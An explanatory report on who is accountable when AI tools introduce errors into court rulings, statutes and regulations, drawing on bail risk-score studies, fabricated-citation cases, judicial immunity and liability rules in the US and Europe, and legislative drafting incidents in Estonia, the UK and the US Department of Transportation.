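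Racial disparities grew in the Virginia courts where the nonviolent risk score had the most influence, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants than to black defendants with the same high score. Stevenson and Doleac found no such increase statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in the racial gap in sentence lengths.

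The evidence elsewhere is mixed. In the mid-Atlantic city, people whom judges detained against the tool's advice were more likely to be non-white, homeless or without a phone number than people released in line with it. They also had more prior arrests, so this comparison alone does not prove bias. In Kentucky, a risk tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found that the tool had little effect on racial differences, but they found some signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

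A court can look for this pattern by comparing override rates for defendants with the same score. The pattern would be much harder to find in legal research. A judge might check an AI summary closely when it favours the side that seemed likely to lose, and accept it without checking when it favours the other side. The summaries have no score to hold constant, and a log of which ones the judge accepted or rejected would not show how carefully the judge had read each one.

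### From risk scores to drafts and summaries

The bail studies are weak evidence about legal research and drafting. A risk score comes with a file that the judge can still read, but a judge may read a summary instead of the file and so lose the best chance of noticing an error. The small effect of risk scores in Wisconsin is therefore little reassurance about summaries.

On the other hand, judges should be better at spotting a false citation than a faulty risk score. They can look up a precedent, whereas they have no way to look up what a defendant will do next month. They are also experts in law rather than in forecasting crime, and expertise may matter a lot here. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more. But judges will only spot a false citation if they check,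 and in the Neals and Wingate rulings, the AI-assisted drafts went out before the usual checks.

Judges can be much more suspicious of a draft's citations than of a recommendation to release someone, because wrongly rejecting a genuine citation usually wastes a few minutes in a database, while wrongly rejecting the recommendation keeps a person detained. The main danger is the errors that reviewers miss. If 100 drafts each contain one false citation and reviewers catch 60% of them, 40 rulings will still go out with a false citation.

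Kentucky's experience is probably the most relevant to tools that draft rulings. Adding a recommendation there changed decisions even though the information stayed the same, so a draft that names a winner may influence a judge more than a list of the same authorities without a conclusion. A judge may also feel safer adopting a draft from a tool that the court has approved.

Direct tests with language models are hard to find. Judge Rodriguez, the Texas judge who uses AI to prepare for hearings, compared his 130-page findings of fact with a version that AI later drafted from the public filings. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports his estimate that a checked AI draft could have produced an answer in two months instead of ten. This was a speed comparison in a single case, and he already knew the evidence thoroughly, so we can learn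 little from it about which errors he would miss in an unfamiliar case.

Los Angeles judges and court attorneys collaborated on *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Courts issue default judgments when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. Human review matters a great deal in these cases because no defendant is there to point out mistakes by the plaintiff or the software.

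It is unclear whether any controlled experiment has tested sitting judges on AI drafts or summaries with planted errors. The bail and sentencing trials did not test this, because their tools produced scores and recommendations instead of legal text. Researchers could plant errors to measure how many judges catch, but they would also need to include error-free drafts to measure how often judges reject correct ones. Judges who knew about the test would probably read more carefully than usual.

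### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 40 such policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments accept tools that make serious mistakes because a person will review the output.
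2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The rule therefore makes a flawed tool look acceptable without making it safe, and lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to the reviewer.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works. He wants the public to then be able to review that evidence. Hindi's *Green* (2025), a University of Michigan news item, quotes him as saying that reviewers often have many cases and little time. The mid-Atlantic bail hearings fit this description. They generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges had usually decided beforehand.

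The results from that city support the second step of the argument. But in Wisconsin the judge made fewer errors than the tool would have made alone, so human review can work.

Kentucky's experience shows that the way a tool presents its results can change decisions substantially, so courts could design tools that encourage more scrutiny. For example, a tool could show the evidence without a recommendation, or require judges to give reasons for agreeing with it. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they overrode the tool, which made agreeing slightly easier. Virginia's judges needed no written reason to refuse to divert a low-risk offender, because an ordinary jail term still complied with the guidelines. But if a few words are enough to meet a requirement for reasons, judges may soon repeat the same ones in every case.

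A judge can answer each question before seeing the tool's answer, then look again at the ones where the two disagree. Suppose a judge working alone gets 15 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, the tool gets 10 wrong, and they are both wrong on three. The two will then disagree on 19 questions. If the judge picks the right answer to 13 of those on review, nine answers will be wrong in total, compared with 15 without the tool. The nine include the three shared errors, which the judge never reviews because the two answers agree. The method also doesn't help when the tool writes a summary that the judge reads instead of the file.

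Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on relevant facts that the tool leaves out, such as whether a defendant can afford bail. This is promising because some judges in their study already did it well, but the study did not test the training. The best judges had no more experience than the others, so practice alone does not seem to be enough.

**Unaided judges also err.** A judge using a tool, even with imperfect review, may still make fewer wrong decisions than a judge working alone. If so, banning the tool would leave more people with wrong decisions. This is a good reason to compare decisions made with the tool to those the court made before. In Wisconsin, that comparison showed no improvement in accuracy. The argument also does not address Green's main complaint. A court needs evidence for whichever reason it gives for adopting a tool, either published figures showing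 that the tool reduces errors or evidence that judges catch the tool's errors.

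## Who answers for an AI error in a ruling?

The judge who signs a ruling is accountable for everything in it but is almost never liable for damages if it contains a mistake. Someone who loses money because of an AI error can often get the ruling corrected if they find the error in time, but compensation is usually hard to get from the judge, the court or the company that provides the tool.

### An oven that never worked

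Suppose Ana, who runs a café, sues a supplier for $40,000 over an oven that never worked. The court's research tool finds a real precedent but misstates it as giving buyers 14 days to complain. The seller in that case argued for a 14-day limit, and the appeal court rejected it. A clerk copies the tool's sentence into a draft ruling. The judge signs the ruling, and Ana loses because she complained on day 20.

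The supplier now has $40,000 it should have paid Ana. The simplest remedy is to make the supplier pay, but first she has to get the ruling changed.

### Getting the ruling corrected

In an American federal court, Ana would have 28 days after the judgment to ask the judge to change it, and normally 30 days to appeal. She might also be able to have the case reopened later. In *Kemp v. United States* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that a judge's legal error counts as a "mistake" that can justify reopening a final judgment. The request must come within a reasonable time and no more than a year after the judgment. A court may decide that someone who let the appeal deadline pass has already waited too long.

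Asking the judge can be quick. In the New Jersey and Mississippi cases, the judges acted the day after lawyers pointed out the errors. An appeal is slower and helps only if the error affected the result. If the judge had also found that Ana broke the oven herself, the misread precedent would make no difference.

An appeal may also cost more than it is worth, because American litigants normally pay their own lawyers even when they win. Suppose an appeal costs Ana $12,000 and gives her a 60% chance of recovering the $40,000. On average, she gains 0.6 × $40,000 − $12,000, or $12,000. If the oven had cost $15,000, she would lose $3,000 on average, so it would make financial sense to accept a ruling she knows is wrong. With these costs and odds, appealing any claim below $20,000 loses money on average.

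Appeals courts differ on who should redo a faulty ruling. In the Mississippi case, the Fifth Circuit assigned a new judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The Georgia Supreme Court sent Hannah Payne's murder case back to the same trial judge but ordered the judge to write the new ruling without help from either side's lawyers (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026, *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court*). Payne's own lawyer told the justices that he had not noticed the bad citations, so the correction resulted from the court's own checks.

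A correction can also hurt the side that won. In June 2026, Georgia's Court of Appeals cancelled part of a ruling in favour of three former school employees who had sued for race discrimination. Their own lawyer had drafted the order, which contained several legal errors and at least one hallucinated case, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*. The employees now have to reargue claims that had survived the original ruling.

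It is less clear whether misuse of AI should invalidate a ruling if nobody can show an error in it. The highest court in Chubut, Argentina, requires proof of harm. Spain has no express rule, according to El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, an autumn 2026 forum of legal writers. One contributor, Rafael Villafáñez Gallego, says the authorities have so far responded mainly with penalties.

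### The Spanish fine

Spain's judicial council, the CGPJ, fined a provincial court judge €1,000 in April 2026 after the judge used ChatGPT for a draft judgment. The judge had uploaded the file of a civil appeal without telling the rest of the panel. El Español's *El primer expediente a un juez por usar IA en una sentencia* (2026) reports that the other members found out when they received the draft to sign, because it still contained parts of the chatbot conversation. They told the president of their court, who informed the council.

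The council's disciplinary prosecutor, Ricardo Conde, also wanted a 15-day suspension for "inexcusable ignorance" of judicial duties. El Español's *Primer expediente a un juez por hacer una sentencia con IA* (2026) describes his reasoning. The judge claimed to have used ChatGPT only to polish a finished text, but had asked it to make the result "a bit longer", and it produced a new version. Conde concluded that the chatbot had written the ruling.

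The disciplinary commission rejected that charge by six votes to one. It found that the judge had used AI as an aid, not a substitute, partly because the panel had already agreed on the result and the legal grounds. The public prosecutor's office saw no breach and wanted the council to close the case.

The fine was for revealing facts from the judge's work "outside the established channels of judicial information", according to the council's announcement, quoted in El País' *El Poder Judicial sanciona a un juez por usar Chat GPT* (2026). A judge who did the same with an approved court system might therefore have escaped punishment. The charges did not concern an invented case or any other error in the draft, so we can learn little from the decision about how Spain would treat the judge who signed Ana's ruling.

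### Discipline in the United States

American courts have mostly punished the lawyers who supplied fake citations and only warned the judges who adopted them. In Payne's case, the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, may not appear before the Georgia Supreme Court for six months and must take extra training. The justices strongly encouraged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, an appeal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing invented cases. A court commissioner, who has since become a judge, had approved an order containing the fabricated material, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026). The appeal court warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders.

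The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* mentions no penalties for Neals or Wingate, the two federal judges whose staff used AI. The R Street Institute, commenting on such cases, wrote that judges face few formal consequences for AI errors.

One reason is that disciplinary bodies usually leave legal mistakes to appeal courts. US federal law allows a misconduct complaint to be dismissed if it directly concerns the merits of a ruling. Otherwise, a government or a wealthy litigant could use complaints to threaten a judge whose decisions it disliked. A draft opinion by the Consultative Council of European Judges, CCJE (2024), also warns that judges lack personal independence if the rules on their accountability are unclear or inadequate.

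A New York bill would make an exception for fake law. State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced it in November 2026 and hopes to pass it in 2027. The Queens Daily Eagle (2026) reports that a ruling containing "fabricated legal authority" could be misconduct, and that the state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how far the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome. *NY Bill Takes Aim At Judges' Use Of Fake AI Legal Authority* (Berg, 2026) reports that the bill is aimed at judges who act recklessly and could lead to a referral for impeachment.

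The rule is fairly easy to apply without second-guessing a judge's reasoning because it focuses on fabricated law. But it would probably not cover Ana's case, because the precedent exists and the tool misread it. Even if the rule did apply, a sanction against the judge would not get her any money.

### Suing the judge, the clerk or the state

American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even when they make serious errors. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), a judge had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter without holding a hearing or appointing a lawyer for the girl. The US Supreme Court held that the daughter could not sue him, because approving the request was a judicial act and he had not clearly lacked all jurisdiction. Ana's claim would therefore fail. The usual justification for this immunity is that almost every case has a loser,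 and judges who feared being sued might favour whichever side seemed more likely to sue.

The clerk is probably protected too. In *Oliva v. Heller* (1988), a federal appeals court extended a judge's immunity to a law clerk who was helping the judge decide a case. The court, as the clerk's employer, can dismiss or retrain the clerk. Suing the federal government instead does not get around the immunity, because the law that permits such lawsuits also lets the government rely on the judge's immunity.

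Several European countries also protect the judge but let the injured party claim from the state under certain conditions.

| Country | When the state pays for a wrong ruling |
|---|---|
| United States (federal courts) | Practically never in a civil case like Ana's |
| Spain | If the Supreme Court first recognises a judicial error, which has to be obvious |
| France | For gross fault or a denial of justice |
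| Germany | Only if the judge's breach of duty was a crime |

When the state pays compensation in Spain, it can recover the money from a judge who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. An overturned ruling does not in itself entitle anyone to compensation.

EU law also allows a claim against the state if a court of last resort manifestly breaches EU law. The case that established this, *Köbler v. Austria* (2003), resembles Ana's. An Austrian court had misread an earlier judgment of the EU's Court of Justice and wrongly refused a professor a pay supplement. The Court of Justice agreed that the Austrian court had broken EU law but did not consider the breach manifest, so the professor got nothing. A ruling that relied on a nonexistent case would be harder to defend. However, Ana's case is an ordinary commercial dispute, which national law would probably decide.

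Ana would have a more ordinary claim if her own lawyer had introduced the error, because lawyers owe their clients competent work. The supplier's lawyer generally owes her no such duty, although a court can fine that lawyer or order the lawyer to pay some of her costs.

### The court body that bought the tool

Ana might argue that the court administration should never have bought a tool that presents a losing argument as a ruling. In the United States, she would again face immunity. The federal government is not liable for discretionary policy choices, and a decision to buy a research tool may well count as one. State rules vary.

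Spanish law allows claims for the "abnormal functioning" of the justice system, such as a lost file or an extreme delay. Ana could plausibly argue that a defective tool supplied by the administration also qualifies, but the state would reply that her loss came from the content of a judgment, for which she needs a finding of judicial error. It is unclear which argument would prevail.

Under Spain's January 2026 instruction, judges must review an AI draft personally, completely and critically, and they alone remain responsible for the ruling, according to the bar's summary (Abogacía Española, 2026). The instruction also limits judges to official tools, so they answer for drafts from tools that other people chose. They can refuse to use those tools, but they can't switch to better unofficial ones.

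### The vendor

The vendor's contract is with the court, which loses little from Ana's ruling beyond the staff time needed to redo it. Ana bore the loss but has no contract with the vendor. Even if she could claim under the court's contract, software contracts commonly disclaim accuracy and limit damages to the fees paid. If the $314,000 contract in Los Angeles had such a limit, the maximum damages would cover fewer than eight losses like hers.

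Ana could instead sue for negligence, but American law generally does not make companies pay for purely financial losses they cause to strangers. One exception makes people liable if they carelessly supply information to guide a limited group in a business transaction. She would have to argue that litigants are such a group. The vendor would answer that it supplied the information to the judge, who had a duty to verify it. Rules that require human review therefore give the vendor a defence.

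The vendor of an AI tool might not share the judge's immunity. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the US Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a court reporter who had failed to produce a transcript, because recording what people said involves no judicial discretion. By analogy, a company that sells summaries of precedents would have difficulty claiming immunity. The vendor of a tool that proposes outcomes might have a stronger claim, because proposing outcomes is closer to the judge's work.

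European countries also differ on compensation for purely financial loss. French law allows it if the claimant proves fault, damage and a causal link. Germany's general negligence rule covers harm to things like health and property, but not financial loss alone.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume part of what they have to show.

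But the directive does not reach Ana's loss. It covers:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm,
- damage to property, and
- the destruction or corruption of data that a person does not use for work.

The directive does not create liability for pure economic loss alone, according to its preamble. A wrong judgment over an unpaid debt, a deposit or a faulty oven usually causes only this kind of loss.

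A person might have a claim if a defective tool led a court to jail them wrongly and they developed depression that needed treatment. The vendor would lose one of its best arguments, that the judge had also been careless, because the directive does not let a third party's contribution to the damage reduce the vendor's liability. The claimant would still need to show that the tool's defect contributed to the imprisonment. No court has yet had a chance to decide such a case under the new rules.

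The European Commission had also proposed an AI liability directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law. That might have helped Ana in a country such as France, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### A secret score in Wisconsin

To sue the vendor, Ana first has to learn that the court used a tool. The best-known American decision on this kind of secrecy is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

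The company treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described groups of offenders instead of him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could see the score and check the information behind it, which came largely from his own answers and public records. It also accepted that the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. But courts may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the report must warn them about its limits. The required warnings include that:

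- the method is secret,
- the scores rest on group data,
- some studies suggested that the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

The warnings are useful, but they do not let a defendant find a mistake in the calculation. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. It is also hard to test a judge's assurance that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

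Later courts have sometimes required more openness. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeal court held that a defendant must be able to see the full risk assessment that a judge used to set his probation conditions. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of a facial recognition search that had led police to a suspect. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit score. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a meaningful explanation of how the scoring company had used her data. Under that ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

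None of these decisions gives Ana a general right to know whether a judge consulted a language model, and no leading American decision seems to either. The EU's AI Act will require courts to tell people about some high-risk tools, but only from December 2027.

Ana also needs different information than Loomis did. He needed to know how the program weighed the facts, but she could find the error without knowing how the model works, by comparing its sentence about the precedent with the published judgment. A court could give her that sentence and its source without revealing a trade secret. In this case she doesn't even need the tool's output, because the clerk copied the sentence into the ruling. She would need the output if the tool had left out a precedent that favoured her.

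### Should the judge take all the blame?

Putting full responsibility on the signing judge has practical advantages. Ana knows whose decision to challenge without having to work out whether the mistake began with the tool, the clerk or the other side. The judge is also the last person who can stop a bad draft, and judges who can blame the software have less reason to check.

Critics reply that the judge may be taking the blame for other people's failures. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Much of the public criticism focused on the pilots' errors, although the design of the automation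 had also left them poorly prepared to take over.

The comparison is weak for an invented case, because a judge has more time than a pilot with minutes to react, and anyone with a legal database can quickly check whether a case exists. It is somewhat stronger for Ana's misread precedent, because somebody has to read the precedent to catch the mistake, though that is a normal part of a judge's job. It is strongest when a court buys software that summarises 300-page files and then cuts the time judges have to read them. Only the judge's name appears on the ruling, even though the managers who set that schedule have made some errors almost inevitable.

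Payne's case shows how blame can fall mainly on one person. Leslie was suspended, while the court only admonished the district attorney's office. Two justices opposed even the admonishment, because the district attorney had apologised and punished Leslie severely. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.'s Office, Over “Vehement” Dissent* (2026), the office promised after the hearing to expand its internet policies "to specifically address the use of artificial intelligence". This suggests that it had no specific AI policy when Leslie wrote the briefs. The majority was right to include the office, since suspending one prosecutor does not prevent the same error by another who has no instructions. Blame can also fall on people below the judge, as in New Jersey, where the public explanation centred on a student intern.

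Judicial immunity complicates both positions. The judge in Ana's case would take the blame but pay nothing, so Ana would bear the cost of the appeal or, if she missed the deadline, the whole $40,000. Holding the judge more responsible would spare Ana this only if it prevented the error.

Courts could keep the judge accountable for the ruling and make someone else pay for the damage. For example, a court could reimburse the cost of a successful appeal when a tool it supplied caused the error, and its contract with the vendor could require the vendor to cover part of that cost. If one ruling in 2,000 led to such an appeal, at $12,000 each, the scheme would cost $6 per ruling. Vendors would probably raise their prices, but a vendor whose tool made fewer errors could offer better terms.

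The main objection is that a litigant whose judge misread the same precedent without AI would still get nothing. That is unfair, and a scheme covering all obvious legal errors would avoid it at a higher cost. But a court that buys one tool for hundreds of judges can insure against the tool's mistakes more easily than Ana can.

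## Who answers for an AI error in a law or regulation?

No one person is responsible for a statute in the way a judge is responsible for a ruling they sign. Officials draft it, committees amend it and members vote on it, so each can blame the others for a mistake. Voters can remove the politicians and an employer can dismiss an official, but courts rarely strike down a statute for careless drafting. Courts have more power over regulations, especially in the United States, where a judge can strike one down if the agency's reasons for it are poor.

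### A mistaken text is still law

In 2005, the US Senate passed a bill under which Medicare would rent certain medical equipment for 13 months. A clerk mistakenly wrote 36 months in the copy sent to the House of Representatives, which passed that version. The clerk then changed the number back, and the president signed a text that the House had never approved. Courts rejected challenges to the law because, under a rule from 1892, they accept the copy signed by the presiding officers of both houses as the one Congress passed.

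British judges have a little more freedom. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords held that a court may correct an obvious drafting error if it is sure what Parliament meant and roughly what words it would have used. Judges are likely to be more reluctant if the correction would make someone owe tax or face punishment.

When the Estonian parliament accidentally stopped taxing online casinos, the MP Tanel Tein argued that it had obviously intended to tax them. The casinos still did not owe the lost tax, and their voluntary payments came to nearly €500,000, about an eighth of the revenue at risk.

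Members of parliament are generally immune from lawsuits over how they vote, but EU law sometimes lets people claim compensation from the state over legislation, as it does over court rulings. In *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), the EU's Court of Justice held that a state can owe compensation for a statute that breaches EU law if the breach is serious enough. The French brewery that brought the case over a German beer law eventually lost in the German courts.

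### The dismissed adviser

According to ERR News, Tein and the finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, blamed each other's institutions for the casino error, and Ligi added that the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval, which made mistakes more likely.

On March 16, 2026, Antero Habicht, the director of parliament's chancellery, signed the order dismissing Piia Schults, a committee adviser who had worked for parliament for more than 30 years. ERR's *Riigikogu heitis vallandatud ametnikule ette ka ajakirjandusega suhtlemist* (2026) describes his reasons.

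Schults had prepared a consolidated text, which shows how an act will read once the amendments take effect. It contained two differently worded versions of the same provision, one starting in 2026 and the other in 2027. Habicht concluded that an adviser taking ordinary care would have noticed the difference. Schults explained that the bill had moved quickly and that her workload was heavy. Habicht did not accept this as an excuse, and held that her long experience raised the standard of care he could expect.

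He also gave two reasons unrelated to drafting. Schults learned of the error on January 5 but did not tell the chancellery's managers, who read about it in the news a week later. She then gave a newspaper an interview about rushed lawmaking, which he considered disloyal and one-sided.

The interview makes the dismissal a poor example of accountability for a drafting mistake. ERR's *Official dismissed over faulty gambling tax legislation to contest the decision* reports that Schults believes the interview was probably the main reason for the dismissal. ERR (2026) also reported that she had warned in November that the bill needed more time, and that the chair of the finance committee later confirmed the adviser had complained of too much work. If officials can lose their jobs for publicly explaining how an error happened, parliament will find it harder to learn from the next one.

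Külli Taro, who heads Estonia's council on civil service ethics, spreads the responsibility more widely in ERR's *Expert*. In Taro's view, members are responsible for what they vote for, and the committee should review its bills thoroughly. The adviser has to make sure the text matches what the legislators decided, and Taro notes that Schults had more than a week to do this after the second reading, when only technical corrections were still possible. Taro's view also makes the chancellery, which dismissed Schults, partly responsible for the error, because it answers for the quality of bills when any member may propose one and no member has to be a lawyer.

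Several politicians thought the punishment was too harsh. The speaker of parliament had personally recommended against it. Ligi said, "I don't think a person should be executed for that", according to SBC News. Some members planned to collect signatures for her reinstatement, but Tein's party refused to join because it did not want politicians to interfere in staffing, ERR's *Analyst* reported. The politicians are up for election in March 2027.

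Schults has challenged her dismissal in the Tallinn Administrative Court, according to ERR's *Official fired over casino tax law blunder heading to court* (2026). There seems to be no public ruling yet. The court can decide whether the chancellery treated her lawfully, but not how much of the blame belongs to the minister or the members who voted for the bill.

### If an AI checker had read the bill

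Nobody seems to have run the gambling bill through an AI checker before the vote. If Schults had received a warning about the 2026 tax rate and ignored it, Habicht's case against her would have been stronger, because a warning identifies the clause that a careful reader of a consolidated text might or might not notice.

Her best defence would have been that she had received too many other warnings, for instance if the one about the tax had been among 40, mostly about trivial points. Habicht would probably have rejected this too, since he did not accept workload as an excuse. But if the committee and the ministry had received the same 40 warnings, they could hardly have blamed her alone.

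The harder case is a checker that finds no error in a faulty bill. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bills contain a serious error. An adviser who reads every bill closely misses 5 of them, and a checker working alone misses 10. If their mistakes are independent, only one faulty bill gets past both. But if the adviser stops reading closely whenever the checker finds nothing, all 10 get through, twice as many as before parliament had the software.

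Blame for the extra errors depends on what the adviser's managers did. If they told her to read each bill and still gave her time to do it, she is at fault for not reading them. If they cut that time because they had bought a checker, they bear most of the responsibility. Under the reasoning in the March order, however, a clean report would have been a weak defence for Schults, because her own consolidated text still contained the two conflicting versions.

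The state would have a more direct claim against the vendor than a litigant would have after losing a case because of a court's AI tool. The state would be both the customer and the party that lost the money, so it could sue under the contract. But with the usual cap on damages, it would recover little of a €4 million loss.

A parliament may also face criticism for not using a checker. Few people would have expected Estonia's parliament to have one in January, but now that the prime minister has encouraged it to consider AI checks, it would find a second error of the same kind harder to explain.

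### Copilot in the House of Commons

Staff in the House of Commons Public Bill Office can help British MPs who want to propose their own bill or amend someone else's. In April 2026, a member asked whether Commons officials had used AI to help draft legislation in the past year. Smith (2026) replied in *Legislative Drafting*, on behalf of the commission that runs the House, that staff have access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat but the House keeps no record of whether or when they use it. The member who presents the bill or tables the amendment ultimately takes responsibility for it.

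This makes clear who is politically responsible, but the House still can't trace how an error arose. Suppose an amendment to a housing bill cites section 12 when it should cite section 21. The member has to defend it, but no record shows whether the member asked for the wrong section, an official mistyped it or Copilot supplied it. If Copilot did, the office can't find the other amendments on which staff used it that week. It also can't compare errors in drafts written with and without AI, so it can't tell whether the tool makes its work better or worse.

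One argument against keeping records is that parliament votes on the text, which anyone can read, regardless of who or what wrote it. Members may also want to keep their early plans confidential, but a private log that officials open only after a serious error would address most of that concern. Maintaining the log would take some work, though less than searching hundreds of amendments by hand.

Government bills follow a different route, because specialist lawyers in the Cabinet Office draft them. According to an undated government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office*, officials across government most commonly use AI to check and critique drafts of legislation. A lead human drafter remains responsible for the draft, and parliament for scrutinising it. A missed error could therefore be the fault of the drafter who relied on the check or of the members who failed to catch it, much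 as in Estonia.

No parliament seems to require members or officials to disclose AI use bill by bill. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the British parliament, told Stokel-Walker there needs to be some transparency about what people will declare, when and how. Australia's House of Representatives comes closer than most with a general statement. According to the Parliament of Australia's *AI transparency statement*, the department that supports the House uses AI only for internal administrative tasks.

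Voluntary disclosure does not appear to work. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* reports that researchers examined about 4,200 motions in the UK parliament and identified AI-assisted text in 243 of them, or nearly 6%. None of the members involved had disclosed it. The true number may be lower, because the researchers relied on AI-detection software. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of human-written motions, about 40 of the 243 would be false alarms. Members may also take more care with bills, because motions usually express an opinion and do not change the law.

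### Regulations need reasons

Agencies and ministries write regulations under powers granted by statute, and courts can usually check whether an agency or ministry has used its powers properly. British courts, for example, can cancel a regulation but not an act of Parliament. American courts can strike down both regulations and statutes, but for different reasons.

| | Act of Congress | Federal regulation |
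|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | Both houses and the president | An agency |
| Must the makers give reasons? | No | Usually |
| Can a court strike it down for breaching the constitution? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a court strike it down for poor reasoning? | Almost never | Yes |
| Effect of relying on an invented study | Usually none | Can defeat the regulation |

Congress has this freedom because courts do not require it to prove the facts behind an ordinary economic law. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that such a law may rest on rational speculation without evidence. If a member of Congress persuaded colleagues with a study that a chatbot invented, the resulting law would therefore normally stand.

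An agency has to do more. It generally publishes a proposal, considers the public's comments and issues a final rule with a detailed justification. People whom the rule harms can then ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, sets out the Supreme Court's test, under which a rule fails if the agency:

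- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or
- gave one too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

The test comes from a 1983 case that the US Department of Transportation lost. Its road safety agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because manufacturers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags.

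An unverified AI draft could fail in the same way. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments on a new truck brake and has a model summarise them. The summary leaves out a manufacturer's warning that the brake fails in extreme cold, so the final rule does not mention it. A trucking company could sue on the ground that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. The government's lawyers could not defend the rule with a new argument about cold weather, because courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when issuing it.

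Judges have to consider whether an error did any harm, so an invented footnote may not matter if three real studies support the same point.

### "Good enough" at the Department of Transportation

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December, where the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting.

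The presenter reportedly called most of the text in the introductions to these rules "word salad". That attitude is risky because an agency normally uses the introduction to explain its reasons and respond to comments. If Gemini writes it badly and nobody corrects it, the rule may fail in court even if its requirements are sensible. One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced at the demonstration also seemed to be missing the text of the regulation.

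The department expects its staff to catch such errors, but it has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. It had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, according to an employee briefed on the matter. These are plans and early trials, so they do not show how carefully staff will check the finished rules.

The law requires an agency to consider the relevant factors and respond to comments. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, makes the broader argument that an official who merely proofreads an AI draft may have done neither. On this argument, a court could set aside a rule with no factual errors because nobody at the agency had thought it through. Ascher acknowledges that courts have not tested the idea.

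The main obstacle for a challenger is proving that an official approved 200 pages without reading them. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that courts should not normally question officials about how they reached a decision, and later courts have allowed such questioning mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith. A mistake in the published reasons is much easier to prove, so early lawsuits are more likely to rely on one.

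### Challenges so far

No court seems to have struck down an American regulation because an agency used AI to write it. Former federal officials have warned that a court could do so, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Judges already examine the Department of Transportation's reasons closely. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions* reported that appeal judges recently questioned whether the department had justified its safety rationale for restricting foreign truckers' licences, although nothing suggests that AI was involved.

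In the closest case about fabricated evidence, a federal judge found that the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026). It is unclear whether the judge attributed the citations to AI.

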